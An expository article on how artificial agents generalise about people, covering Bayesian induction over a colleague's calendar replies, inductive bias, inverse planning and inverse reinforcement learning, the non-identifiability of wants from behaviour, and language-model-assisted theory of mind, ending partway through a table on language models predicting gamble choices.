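# How artificial agents form generalisations about people from observed behaviour

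## What does it mean for a machine to learn about people by induction?

An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses what to say or do, such as a program that ranks articles for a reader, a robot in a shared workshop, or an assistant that keeps a team's calendar. An artificial agent that deals with people needs expectations about them. It forms these by induction, which means reasoning from a record of how people behaved before to cases that have not come up yet. The resulting claim, such as "this person declines Friday meetings", is a generalisation.

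The term "induction" comes from philosophy. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses it for any inference from the observed to the unobserved, or to a general law. Her example, taken from David Hume, is the inference that a loaf of bread will nourish people because similar-looking bread has done so before. Dictionaries often restrict the word to inferences from particular cases to a general law. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *The Problem of Induction*, rejects that definition as outdated and too narrow. The wider sense suits machines better, because an assistant that predicts one refusal next Friday has made an induction even if it has not generalised about Fridays.

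Deduction guarantees a true conclusion if the premises are true, but induction does not. If a colleague declines every Friday meeting and the budget review is on a Friday, she will decline the budget review. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Learning Issues*, compares both with a third kind of inference, abduction, which hypothesises what may be true of a particular case (she is not answering today, so perhaps she is travelling). Most agents need both induction and deduction. *Preliminary Steps Toward the Automation of Induction*, a 1986 conference paper by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes how a system induces general rules from instances, then applies them by deduction where its knowledge of the situation is incomplete.

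### Eight Fridays

Suppose an assistant has access to a team's calendar. A colleague is invited to a meeting on each of eight Fridays, and she declines seven times and accepts once. These are observational data, meaning records of what a person did when the agent had not arranged a test. The record is selective because it includes the day and her answer, but not who called the meeting, how long it was to last or what else she had planned.

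Next the assistant needs candidate hypotheses. The plainest family of them holds that she declines any given Friday invitation with some fixed probability θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and that the assistant does not know θ. To choose among the values it can use Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes:

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The prior, p(H), is the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood, p(E | H), is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, p(H | E), is the posterior, and p(E) only scales the posteriors so that they add up to one.

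Under a uniform prior, every value of θ is equally plausible at the start. The likelihood of seven refusals and one acceptance, in the order they came, is θ⁷(1 − θ). This is about 0.004 at θ = 0.5 and about 0.049 at θ = 0.875, so the likelihood is more than twelve times higher at the second value. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalising gives a posterior density of 72θ⁷(1 − θ). The probability that she declines the next invitation is the mean of θ under that posterior, which is 72 × (1/9 − 1/10) = 0.8.

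Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that, with a uniform prior, the probability of another occurrence after n occurrences in N trials is (n + 1)/(N + 2). For seven refusals in eight Fridays, this gives (7 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.8. The estimate is closer to one half than the raw frequency of 0.875, as if the assistant had seen one refusal and one acceptance before it started, and this effect weakens as observations accumulate. After eight Fridays, 95% of the posterior still lies between roughly 0.52 and 0.97, so she may decline only slightly more often than not, or almost always.

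If the assistant stores only the figure 0.8, it loses the amount of evidence behind it. Seventy-nine refusals in 98 invitations also give 0.8, but one further acceptance would lower that estimate only to 0.79, while it would lower the estimate from eight Fridays to 0.73. An agent therefore needs to store the counts to revise its estimate correctly later.

When a manager asks for a slot next week, the assistant applies its stored generalisation and judges that she will probably decline Friday. Whether to propose Friday also depends on the stakes. With a 0.2 chance of acceptance, proposing it is worthwhile only if the benefit of her accepting is more than four times the harm of her refusing. The assistant should pick another day for a routine catch-up, but still ask her about Friday if the meeting can't happen on any other day.

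### The reason behind the refusals

This calculation does not depend on why she declines. Her reason may not matter for predicting another Friday, but it does if the manager suggests Thursday. If she dislikes meetings, she will probably decline that too, but if she does not work on Fridays or looks after her children that day, she will probably come.

Suppose, for illustration, that each explanation has a prior of one third and implies an 85% chance that she declines on a Friday. All three then have the same likelihood whatever she answers on the eight Fridays, so the posterior equals the prior. This would still be true after eighty Fridays. Her answer on a single Thursday would be much more informative if the chance of her declining were 85% under the explanation that she dislikes meetings and 10% under the other two.

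| Hypothesis | Prior | After eight Fridays | Chance that she declines Thursday | After she accepts one Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes meetings | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Does not work on Fridays | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Has childcare on Fridays | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Before that Thursday the assistant should put the chance of a refusal at 0.35, the average of the three predictions. A second assistant might know that half the department works a four-day week, and start with probabilities of 0.1 for dislike, 0.6 for the day off and 0.3 for childcare. It would arrive at 0.175 from the same observations. When the observations fit every hypothesis equally well, the assistants' estimates differ only because their priors do.

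The Thursday evidence fits the day-off and childcare explanations equally well. To tell them apart, the assistant would need another kind of case, such as a short call during school hours or a term in which the nursery moves her to Wednesdays. If childcare is the reason, her refusals should change days when the nursery schedule does.

Taken literally, "she never attends on Fridays" gives the single acceptance a likelihood of zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates the hypothesis at once. People make exceptions, so a usable hypothesis about them has to allow for some. It also has to be among the hypotheses the assistant considers. Perhaps she declines because one particular manager calls the Friday meetings. If the assistant never considered that explanation, the explanation has a prior of zero, and observing more Fridays won't raise its probability.

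Laplace used his rule to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow from the count of past sunrises, but added that the probability is far greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. Similarly, a scheduler would learn more from one line of the colleague's contract than from months of replies.

### Why a learner needs a bias

The figure of 0.8 rests on assumptions that the eight replies do not supply. Henderson separates the rules of probability from two further commitments, the choice of model and the choice of prior. The model treats the Fridays as draws from an urn with a fixed mixture of balls. One way to express this is exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. Henderson suggests that it is a natural formal version of Hume's idea that the future resembles the past. It is a strong assumption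 to make about people. The figure is 0.8 whether the one acceptance comes after the seven refusals or before them, although her Fridays might have just become free in the first case and just filled up in the second.

The uniform prior is no more neutral. Laplace defended it by the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one over another. Henderson reports the standard objection that the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If the calendar also allows "tentative" as a reply, and the assistant starts out indifferent among three answers instead of two, the same record gives (7 + 1)/(8 + 3), or about 0.73. The LessWrong article *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule gives any event a 50% chance at the first step, and so typically overestimates the chance of events that have never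 happened. If a colleague has not resigned in eight weeks, the rule gives a 10% chance that she resigns next week. The article recommends a lower starting probability, based on comparable cases or common sense.

In machine learning, such assumptions are called inductive bias. *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell, 1980) defines a bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than strict consistency with the instances, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. The term does not imply prejudice. A prior is one form of inductive bias. Other forms are the list of hypotheses an agent considers and the choice of which details of an invitation to record.

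A learner cannot make predictions from the data alone; it must have other grounds for preferring some hypotheses. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with two imaginary agents, whose reasoning can be adapted to a calendar whose owner has accepted one invitation and declined seven. The first agent holds that she will never accept another invitation, and the second that she will never decline another. Both classify all eight past replies correctly but disagree about every future one, and nothing in the record favours either agent. Even expecting a new case to turn out like an old one that is identical in every measured respect goes beyond the data.

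This is a practical version of a problem that Hume published in 1739. He asked what argument could justify inferring future cases from past ones. Logic alone cannot supply it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. A woman who has declined for two months can accept next week. Experience cannot supply it either, because arguing that habits will last this time since they usually have already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume concluded that people make the inference from custom, not reason. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem. Henderson describes a modest position, held by Colin Howson, that inductive reasoning is sound relative to its premises. On this view, Bayes' rule determines what to conclude from a prior and some observations, but the prior has to come from somewhere else.

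In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman sharpened the difficulty by showing that the same observations can support conflicting generalisations. A thing is "grue" if it is green when observed before tomorrow and blue when observed from then on. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports predicting both that emeralds observed tomorrow will be green and that they will be blue. Russell thought that builders of AI had to take this problem seriously, because a system that forms its own concepts and has no common sense may well form some as odd as grue.

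Russell's remedy was to bring in regularities from outside the case. A traveller who hears her first Italian speak Italian concludes that all Italians do, but when she learns that his name is Giuseppe, she does not conclude that all Italians are called Giuseppe. She has only one instance in each case, but she already believes from other countries that people in one country mostly share a language and that almost every social group uses a variety of names. He answers the grue problem with the broader rule that a whole class of objects does not change its intrinsic properties at some absolute date.

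That last rule works less well for people than for emeralds. "She declines Friday meetings until the end of August and accepts them afterwards" has the same form as grue, but it could easily be true, since school terms and contracts begin and end on particular dates. So an agent cannot reject such hypotheses on form alone and needs to know something about how people's weeks are organised.

Many learning systems fall back on Ockham's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The textbook acknowledges that simplicity depends on the language used to state the hypothesis, and defends the preference mainly because it works. On this view, which biases work best is an empirical question. The agents with one exception each are bad learners because they would predict badly, which can be found out by testing them on cases they have not seen.

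### What the conclusion is about, and where it sits

"She declines Friday meetings" is a conclusion about what a person does, and her behaviour over the next few Fridays can directly confirm or undermine it. "She wants Fridays for her children" and "she believes the Friday meeting is optional" are conclusions about what she wants or believes. The agent doesn't observe wants or beliefs, so it has to infer them by asking which ones would explain her choices, and this method makes its own assumptions about how people choose. "Nobody here should call a meeting on a Friday" is a conclusion about a norm, a shared rule about what people in a setting hold to be right.

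Frequency is weak evidence for a norm. A whole office may leave at five because the last good train goes at ten past, without anyone thinking it wrong to stay. Reactions are better evidence. If colleagues object when someone books a Friday meeting, there is probably a rule against it. If an employee apologises each time she declines one, she may accept a rule that people ought to attend. An assistant that infers a norm from frequency alone might tell a new manager that Friday meetings are improper when one employee merely has Fridays off.

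Conclusions of any of these kinds can be held in a model's weights, in its current context or in a written store. Most current assistants run on a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can hold broad expectations about people, for instance that part-time staff often take Fridays off. Such an expectation isn't written as a sentence in the weights, so if it is wrong, nobody can remove it by deleting a line. The current context is the text the model can read when it answers, such as the eight calendar replies. A conclusion the model draws from them can shape the answer and then disappear with the conversation. A written store, such as a file of notes about each colleague, outlasts the conversation, and people can read and correct it.

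The three can work together on one question. For the Friday invitation, the weights supply something like a prior, the context supplies the evidence, and the store keeps the result for the next occasion. The comparison is loose, because a language model shown seven refusals and one acceptance may not behave as if it had computed 0.8.

An agent's later predictions depend heavily on what it stores. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes that an agent's internal representation may be the raw experiences but is typically a compact summary of them. "Declined 7 of 8 Friday invitations, March to April" is compact and leaves all three explanations open. If the summary is shortened to "Dislikes meetings", an assistant that reads only that note in June will expect her to refuse a Thursday meeting, and it cannot tell from the note that all the evidence came from Fridays.

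## How can an agent infer what a person wants from what the person does?

To infer what a colleague wants from her calendar, an agent needs an assumption about how wants produce actions. It can then work out which wants would have made her actions likely. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning, and computer scientists study almost the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods can work well when the assumption is roughly right, but the agent cannot tell from behaviour alone whether it is.

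### One walk through a garden

A woman can walk from her office to the station by a short path along the road or a longer one through a public garden. A navigation assistant sees her take the longer path once and considers two hypotheses, that she likes the garden or that she wants speed. Most people in the area take the direct route, so the assistant starts with a prior of 0.3 for "likes the garden" and 0.7 for "wants speed". It also gives each path a utility, a number for how much that path is worth to her. Under each hypothesis, the path she would prefer has a utility of 1 and the other has a utility of 0.

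If she always took the path she preferred, this one walk would rule out "wants speed". But people get distracted or miss a turning. A common way to allow for this is the noisy-choice formula:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the assistant computes exp(β × utility) for each path and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. β measures how reliably she picks the better path. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the better path. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse one.

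With β = 2, the preferred path has a weight of exp(2), about 7.39, and the other has a weight of exp(0), which is 1, so she takes the path she prefers with probability 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. The likelihood of her taking the longer path is 0.88 if she likes the garden and 0.12 if she wants speed. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.264 and 0.083, so the posterior for "likes the garden" is 0.264/(0.264 + 0.083) = 0.76.

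| β | Chance that she takes the path she prefers | "Likes the garden" after one longer walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Each longer walk multiplies the odds of "likes the garden" by exp(β). Four walks at β = 0.5 raise the odds as much as one walk at β = 2, while at β = −2 each further walk makes it less likely that she likes the garden. The assistant saw the same thing in every row of the table, but the size and even the direction of the update depend on β, which it did not observe.

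The agent can also use the posterior to predict what she will do tomorrow. With β = 2, the chance that she takes the longer path is 0.76 × 0.88 + 0.24 × 0.12, or about 0.70.

### Inverse planning in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied this reasoning to whole paths and compared the results with people's judgements. They describe the setting as a Markov decision problem, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, how each action changes the state and what it costs. In their mazes a straight step costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2 and standing still also costs 1, until the moving figure reaches its goal. A figure that plans well therefore takes the shortest open route. For each possible goal, the model works out how costly every available step would be and uses the noisy-choice formula to turn those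 costs into probabilities. Bayes' rule then reverses the calculation:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

In the first experiment, sixteen participants watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. The wall in the dot's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, participants gave a lower rating to a goal it could have reached more quickly through the gap. They did not mark that goal down when the dot took the same route round a solid wall. Participants therefore considered the routes available to the dot as well as the one it took. Likewise, if roadworks have closed the short path, the woman's walk through the garden is no evidence that she likes it.

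The researchers compared several assumptions about goals. A model in which the dot had a single fixed goal correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.82, and one in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.97. The fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2, because a model with only one goal has to treat every detour as noise. An agent that considers too few kinds of goal can likewise mistake a purposeful person for an erratic one.

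A much cruder rule, that the dot's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards, reached a correlation of 0.96. Inverse planning did better mainly on paths whose latest steps were ambiguous, where participants relied on the earlier part of the route. The gap between the fixed-goal and changing-goal models widened in a second experiment, in which participants saw a whole path and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. The changing-goal model reached 0.95 and the fixed-goal model only 0.57. These correlations are good evidence about how people infer intentions in a simple setting, but they do not show that the inferences are correct, because the dots had no actual wants to compare them with.

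### From behaviour to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward function, which formally describes what someone wants by giving each outcome a number, and learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) start instead from behaviour they assume to be optimal and look for the reward function that it maximises. Two of their algorithms require the person's whole policy, which specifies what she would do in every state. The third works from a finite set of observed paths, which is closer to what an assistant has.

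With a reward function that gives greenery a value and each minute of walking a penalty, an agent could guide the walker anywhere. Copying her policy would only give the agent the instruction "take the longer path", which is no use in a city she has never visited.

Ng and Russell identify degeneracy as the main difficulty, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, including the observed person's. They address this with a heuristic that picks the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from inferior ones. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find this function efficiently. The heuristic is an inductive bias that leads the assistant to suppose that the person has strong reasons for what she does.

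### Different wants, identical behaviour

Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would fit even unlimited observations of behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the noisy-choice formula, β and utility appear only as a product, so a walker with β = 2 and a utility of 1 for the garden behaves exactly like one with β = 1 and a utility of 2, and both prefer the garden.

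Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order. One can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or shift reward among the possible results of an action as long as its average stays the same. One can also apply potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving:

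R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Any combination of these changes preserves the order of policies, and no other change does.

Suppose γ = 1, so that delay doesn't matter, and the woman gets a reward of 0 for entering the garden and 1 for leaving it refreshed. If Φ is 5 inside the garden and 0 elsewhere, the new reward function gives her 5 for entering and −4 for leaving. Both reward functions add up to 1 for the visit, and the same paths are best under both. But the first describes a person who feels better after a walk, while the second describes a person who loves arriving and hates leaving. An assistant that only plans her routes can ignore this difference, but it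 doesn't have enough evidence to record that she hates leaving the garden.

Varied observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that if a person chooses noisily in a known way, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. In the garden example, the observer would watch the woman in other places, including some where the green route is also the quick one. The result depends on the observer knowing how she chooses.

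### Why wants and mistakes cannot be told apart

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that condition. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner covers everything that leads from wants to actions, including biases, habits and errors. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π:

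p(R) = π

The agent sees π and has to work out both p and R. It is assumed to know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so any failure can't be due to too little data.

The first part of the result is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that outputs that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. For instance, the reward function could reward the woman only for getting wet, and the planner could always output her actual behaviour. This pair predicts every step she takes, so her behaviour cannot rule out that she wants only to get wet.

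An agent acting on her behalf would therefore have no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the difference between the best result she could have had and the one she gets. They use an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, for any policy the agent follows, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function.

The second part of the result is that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the thing in question. They construct three absurd explanations that fit the behaviour perfectly and are about as simple as any explanation can be. For the garden, these three and the explanation a sensible observer would give are as follows.

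| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Greenery, and also to catch her train | Fairly well, with some human errors |
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does at each moment | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-rational | To avoid exactly what she does at each moment | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
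| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts as she does whatever she wants |

The absurd explanations are almost as short as any fitting explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces her behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. To write the fully rational explanation, a programmer takes that description and adds two short instructions, one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and one that chooses the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational version gives a reward of −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, then chooses the action with the lowest reward. For the indifferent version, the programmer sets all rewards to zero and lets the planner output the behaviour directly.

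A sensible explanation probably needs more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what that person will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a complete account of a shopper would have to include such details. It would also have to settle what counts as a bias, which the shopper's behaviour doesn't determine. The claim that a sensible explanation needs more information is a conjecture supported by examples. Proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible explanation, which nobody has.

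Even if the sensible explanation were among the simplest, an opposite explanation would fit the behaviour equally well. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner lengthens the program by almost nothing and leaves the behaviour unchanged, because (−β) × (−utility) equals β × utility in the noisy-choice formula. For example, a woman who likes the garden and usually chooses well takes the same walks as one who dislikes it and usually chooses badly.

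Suppose the assistant gives β = 2 and β = −2 equal probability, independently of what she wants. The longer path then has the same overall probability under both hypotheses, so the posterior for "likes the garden" stays at 0.3 however many walks the assistant observes. Asking her would not help this assistant, because her answer is another action, and it would also fit a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants.

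The paper that proves the theorem also describes an exception. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is written as a single character. The result holds for languages in which basic operations, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign, are short. In such a language, the inference still fails if the measure of simplicity also counts running time.

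Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that if a learner begins with no view about human rationality, it cannot acquire one purely by watching people. They do not conclude that wants are unknowable. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree.

### How wrong can the model of choice be?

In most methods, designers assume that people choose optimally, that they follow the noisy-choice formula (Boltzmann rationality), or that they maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random (the maximum causal entropy model). None of these models describes real people accurately, so Skalse and Abate asked how far a person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inference fails.

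In their analysis, the agent has unlimited data and chooses a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if the agent's model were correct. They judge this reward function by two standards. The looser one requires it to make the same behaviour optimal as the true reward function does, and the stricter one requires it to rank all possible policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best behaviour correct | Departures that leave the whole ranking correct |
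|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None; the ranking can be wrong even without a departure |
| Noisy choice | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The noisy-choice model is the most robust to error. A wrong β leaves the ranking intact as long as it is positive. β matters a great deal after one walk, which is why changing it from 2 to 0.5 in the garden example lowered the posterior from 0.76 to 0.41. But as the walks accumulate, any positive β leads to the same conclusion.

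A wrong β still distorts the estimate of how strongly a person wants something. If the woman takes the garden path 88% of the time and the assistant assumes β = 0.5, it has to give the garden a utility of 4 to explain her consistency, compared with 1 if it assumes β = 2. This makes no difference for her own routes if the assistant scales up all her other wants equally. But it matters when an agent weighs her wants against someone else's, because a decisive person will seem to care more than a hesitant one.

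She can easily fail to meet the requirement that she take the best action most often. Suppose she wants speed but doesn't know that the short path exists, and she takes the garden path five evenings in a row. Under β = 2, each walk multiplies the odds by 7.39, so after five the assistant gives "likes the garden" a probability above 0.999. The formula treats her mistakes as independent, which makes five in a row very improbable, but she is making the same mistake each time. Human errors are often systematic in this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which repeated errors mislead a learner that assumes noisy rationality.

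None of the models in the table is reliable if the agent is wrong about the person's situation. Skalse and Abate show that under nearly every plausible model of choice, an agent that is wrong about what actions lead to, or about how heavily the person discounts the future, is not guaranteed to identify the best behaviour correctly. In the garden example, suppose the short path gives an immediate reward of 0.8. With no discounting, both earlier versions of her reward function favour the garden, which is worth 1. If a reward one step later counts only half as much, the version with 0 on entering and 1 on leaving makes the garden worth 0.5, so she should take the short path. The version with 5 and −4 makes it worth 3 and still favours the garden. An assistant that wrongly assumes no discounting has no grounds for choosing between the two versions, even though they now favour different routes.

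This is awkward because designers often set the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate point out that their result concerns exact agreement, and that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give similar recommendations. But when researchers measure the distance between the true and inferred reward functions, they find that even very small errors in the model of choice can make it large.

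### Where the missing assumption can come from

The learner lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. They compare the problem to Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. A modest assumption can help a lot. Suppose the assistant gives β = 2 a probability of 0.95 and β = −2 a probability of 0.05. As it observes more of the longer walks, its confidence that she likes the garden rises, but never above about 0.89. If it excludes negative values of β, its confidence can approach 1.

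It seems safe enough to assume that people mostly do not act against their wants, but more detailed assumptions are more open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments on risky choices in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who builds one view of rationality into an agent is taking a side in such disagreements.

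Other researchers try to describe human error more accurately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several attempts. Evans and colleagues model people who discount hyperbolically, which means they are much more impatient about the near future than about the distant one. Such a person may plan on Monday to walk home the next day, then take the bus on Tuesday. A learner that accounts for this pattern need not conclude that she dislikes walking. Singh and colleagues allow for different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models from behavioural psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. That finding is the best reason to continue this work, although no list of biases will be complete.

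An agent might also learn the pattern of errors from data. Shah and colleagues tried this by learning the model of choice and the reward function in separate steps, and reported considerable practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann call one version promising, in which the agent starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit a person who errs systematically. That starting point is a normative assumption, so the method relaxes the theorem's conditions without contradicting it.

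Evidence about the reasoning inside a person's head would also resolve the ambiguity. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and be judging by the cards, which make it very likely that she is ahead. Or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he is ahead. These opposite wants both lead her to call. If an observer could read the procedure in Alice's head and see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, the observer could tell which outcome she wants.

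This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents. A variable labelled "chance of winning" in a program might not represent that chance, and brains have no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in real life an observer could watch Alice on other occasions, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but that doing so already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

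For some purposes, an agent does not need to infer what a person wants. *Oh, Now I See What You Want* (Lymperopoulos and Scheutz, 2024) describes a learner that does not assume people pursue goals or choose well. In the paper's example, a customer buys either a cheese strudel or baklava each morning, although both are always available and fresh. The learner groups situations in which the customer behaves the same way and ignores details that make no difference, such as whether he is wearing a hat. When his behaviour varies and nothing observable explains it, the learner adds a hidden internal state, p. He buys strudel if p holds and baklava otherwise.

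The hidden state is useful if it predicts other things, for instance that the customer sits down for coffee after a strudel and leaves after baklava. The researchers tested the method only on simple tasks in a small grid world. The method is also inherently limited, because p helps predict what the customer will do but doesn't show which pastry would be better for him. An assistant that has to act in someone's interest also needs to know what would be better for that person.

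### Language models that propose the hypotheses

The classical methods choose from a list of possible wants that a researcher wrote in advance. The navigation assistant had two hypotheses, and neither included the possibility that the woman avoids the short path after dark because it is unlit. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to extend such lists, while still using Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates.

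*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes the basic arrangement. A language model reads the scenario, generates hypotheses about what the person prefers and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. An explicit Bayesian calculation then updates the probabilities of the hypotheses. In the garden example, the model could add the hypothesis "avoids the unlit path". If this has a prior of 0.1, the other two priors are reduced in proportion and β is still 2, then after she takes the longer path in the dark, the posterior for "likes the garden" is 0.59 instead of 0.76, and the posterior for the new hypothesis is 0.22. Observing a few walks in daylight would help to distinguish between these two hypotheses.

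*AutoToM* (2025) extends this to everything unobserved, so the language model also proposes what the person may have seen or believed. This addresses the case of the walker who has never heard of the short path. To keep the calculation manageable, the system uses a small set of hypotheses and removes those that look unlikely before the main inference. As a result, it may permanently discard an unusual explanation that is true.

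The methods also differ in where they get the probability of an action. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model supplies it directly, and the system picks the goal that makes the whole sequence of actions most likely. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) gets it from an explicit planner. Its algorithm lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief, updates the beliefs in each combination as the scene changes, and multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of the action just observed. The list grows quickly, since four goals, three reward settings, three cost settings and five possible beliefs already make 180 combinations. But a reader can see and change the system's assumptions about rationality.

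Robots that work beside people cannot rely on a fixed list of goals either. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) presents a method for inferring a person's goals from what they do and say, which also lets the robot ask a question when the answer is worth the interruption.

A language model can also judge goals without a separate Bayesian step. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) shows models someone stacking lettered blocks and has them assess a list of possible final arrangements. After three actions that put A on S and then C on A, a model correctly picked the arrangement with that stack. Results were mixed when the model had only one action to go on. In one case it named the right goal, and in another it made a mistake when the action involved a block that wasn't prominent in the true goal. In a third it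 gave every goal the same likelihood because the action fitted them all, which is consistent with Bayes' rule.

Longer lists of hypotheses do not remove the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. When a language model estimates that a garden lover would probably take the longer path, its estimate depends on an assumption about how people turn wants into actions. The model learned that assumption from human writing, so it may well resemble the assumptions people share about one another, which the theorem shows a learner needs. But no designer chose it, and it doesn't appear as a number like β that someone could inspect and correct. If the language model overestimates how rational people are, the Bayesian step will treat their mistakes as evidence of what they want.

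## What have language models learned about how people behave?

A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token the writer used. The standard measure of error is the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

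People write a great deal about people, so regularities in behaviour help a language model predict text. After "She had missed the last train, so she called", a model predicts the next words better if it gives "a taxi" a higher probability than "a plumber". From enough text, it learns a very large number of such expectations about people such as stranded travellers, tired parents and angry customers.

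A language model learns what people write, which is an indirect record of what they do. Writers are selective. Suppose 95 of every 100 diners leave a tip, and waiters post online about 1% of those who tip and 60% of those who don't. About three-quarters of the posts will then describe diners who left nothing, and a model that reproduced the posts would greatly overestimate the chance that the next diner won't tip. A lot of writing also concerns what people should do. Safety manuals contain instructions to bend the knees when lifting a box, but hardly anyone writes down how they lift it.

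Editing may also distort what models learn about people. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, point out that revision removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from books, news articles and blog posts. They suggest that models trained on such text may come to expect people to reason better than they really do. They tested whether models have this expectation, but not whether editing causes it.

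### Choices between gambles

Suppose a person can choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is $50, so a person who maximises expected value would take the gamble, but many people would take the $40. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to avoid risk when a gain is fairly likely and to seek it when a gain is unlikely, and that both tendencies reverse for losses.

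Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems of this kind from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people. They described the gambles to five language models and asked what a participant would choose. The models answered directly in one condition and reasoned step by step before answering in the other. The table gives the results for the step-by-step condition.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
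|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
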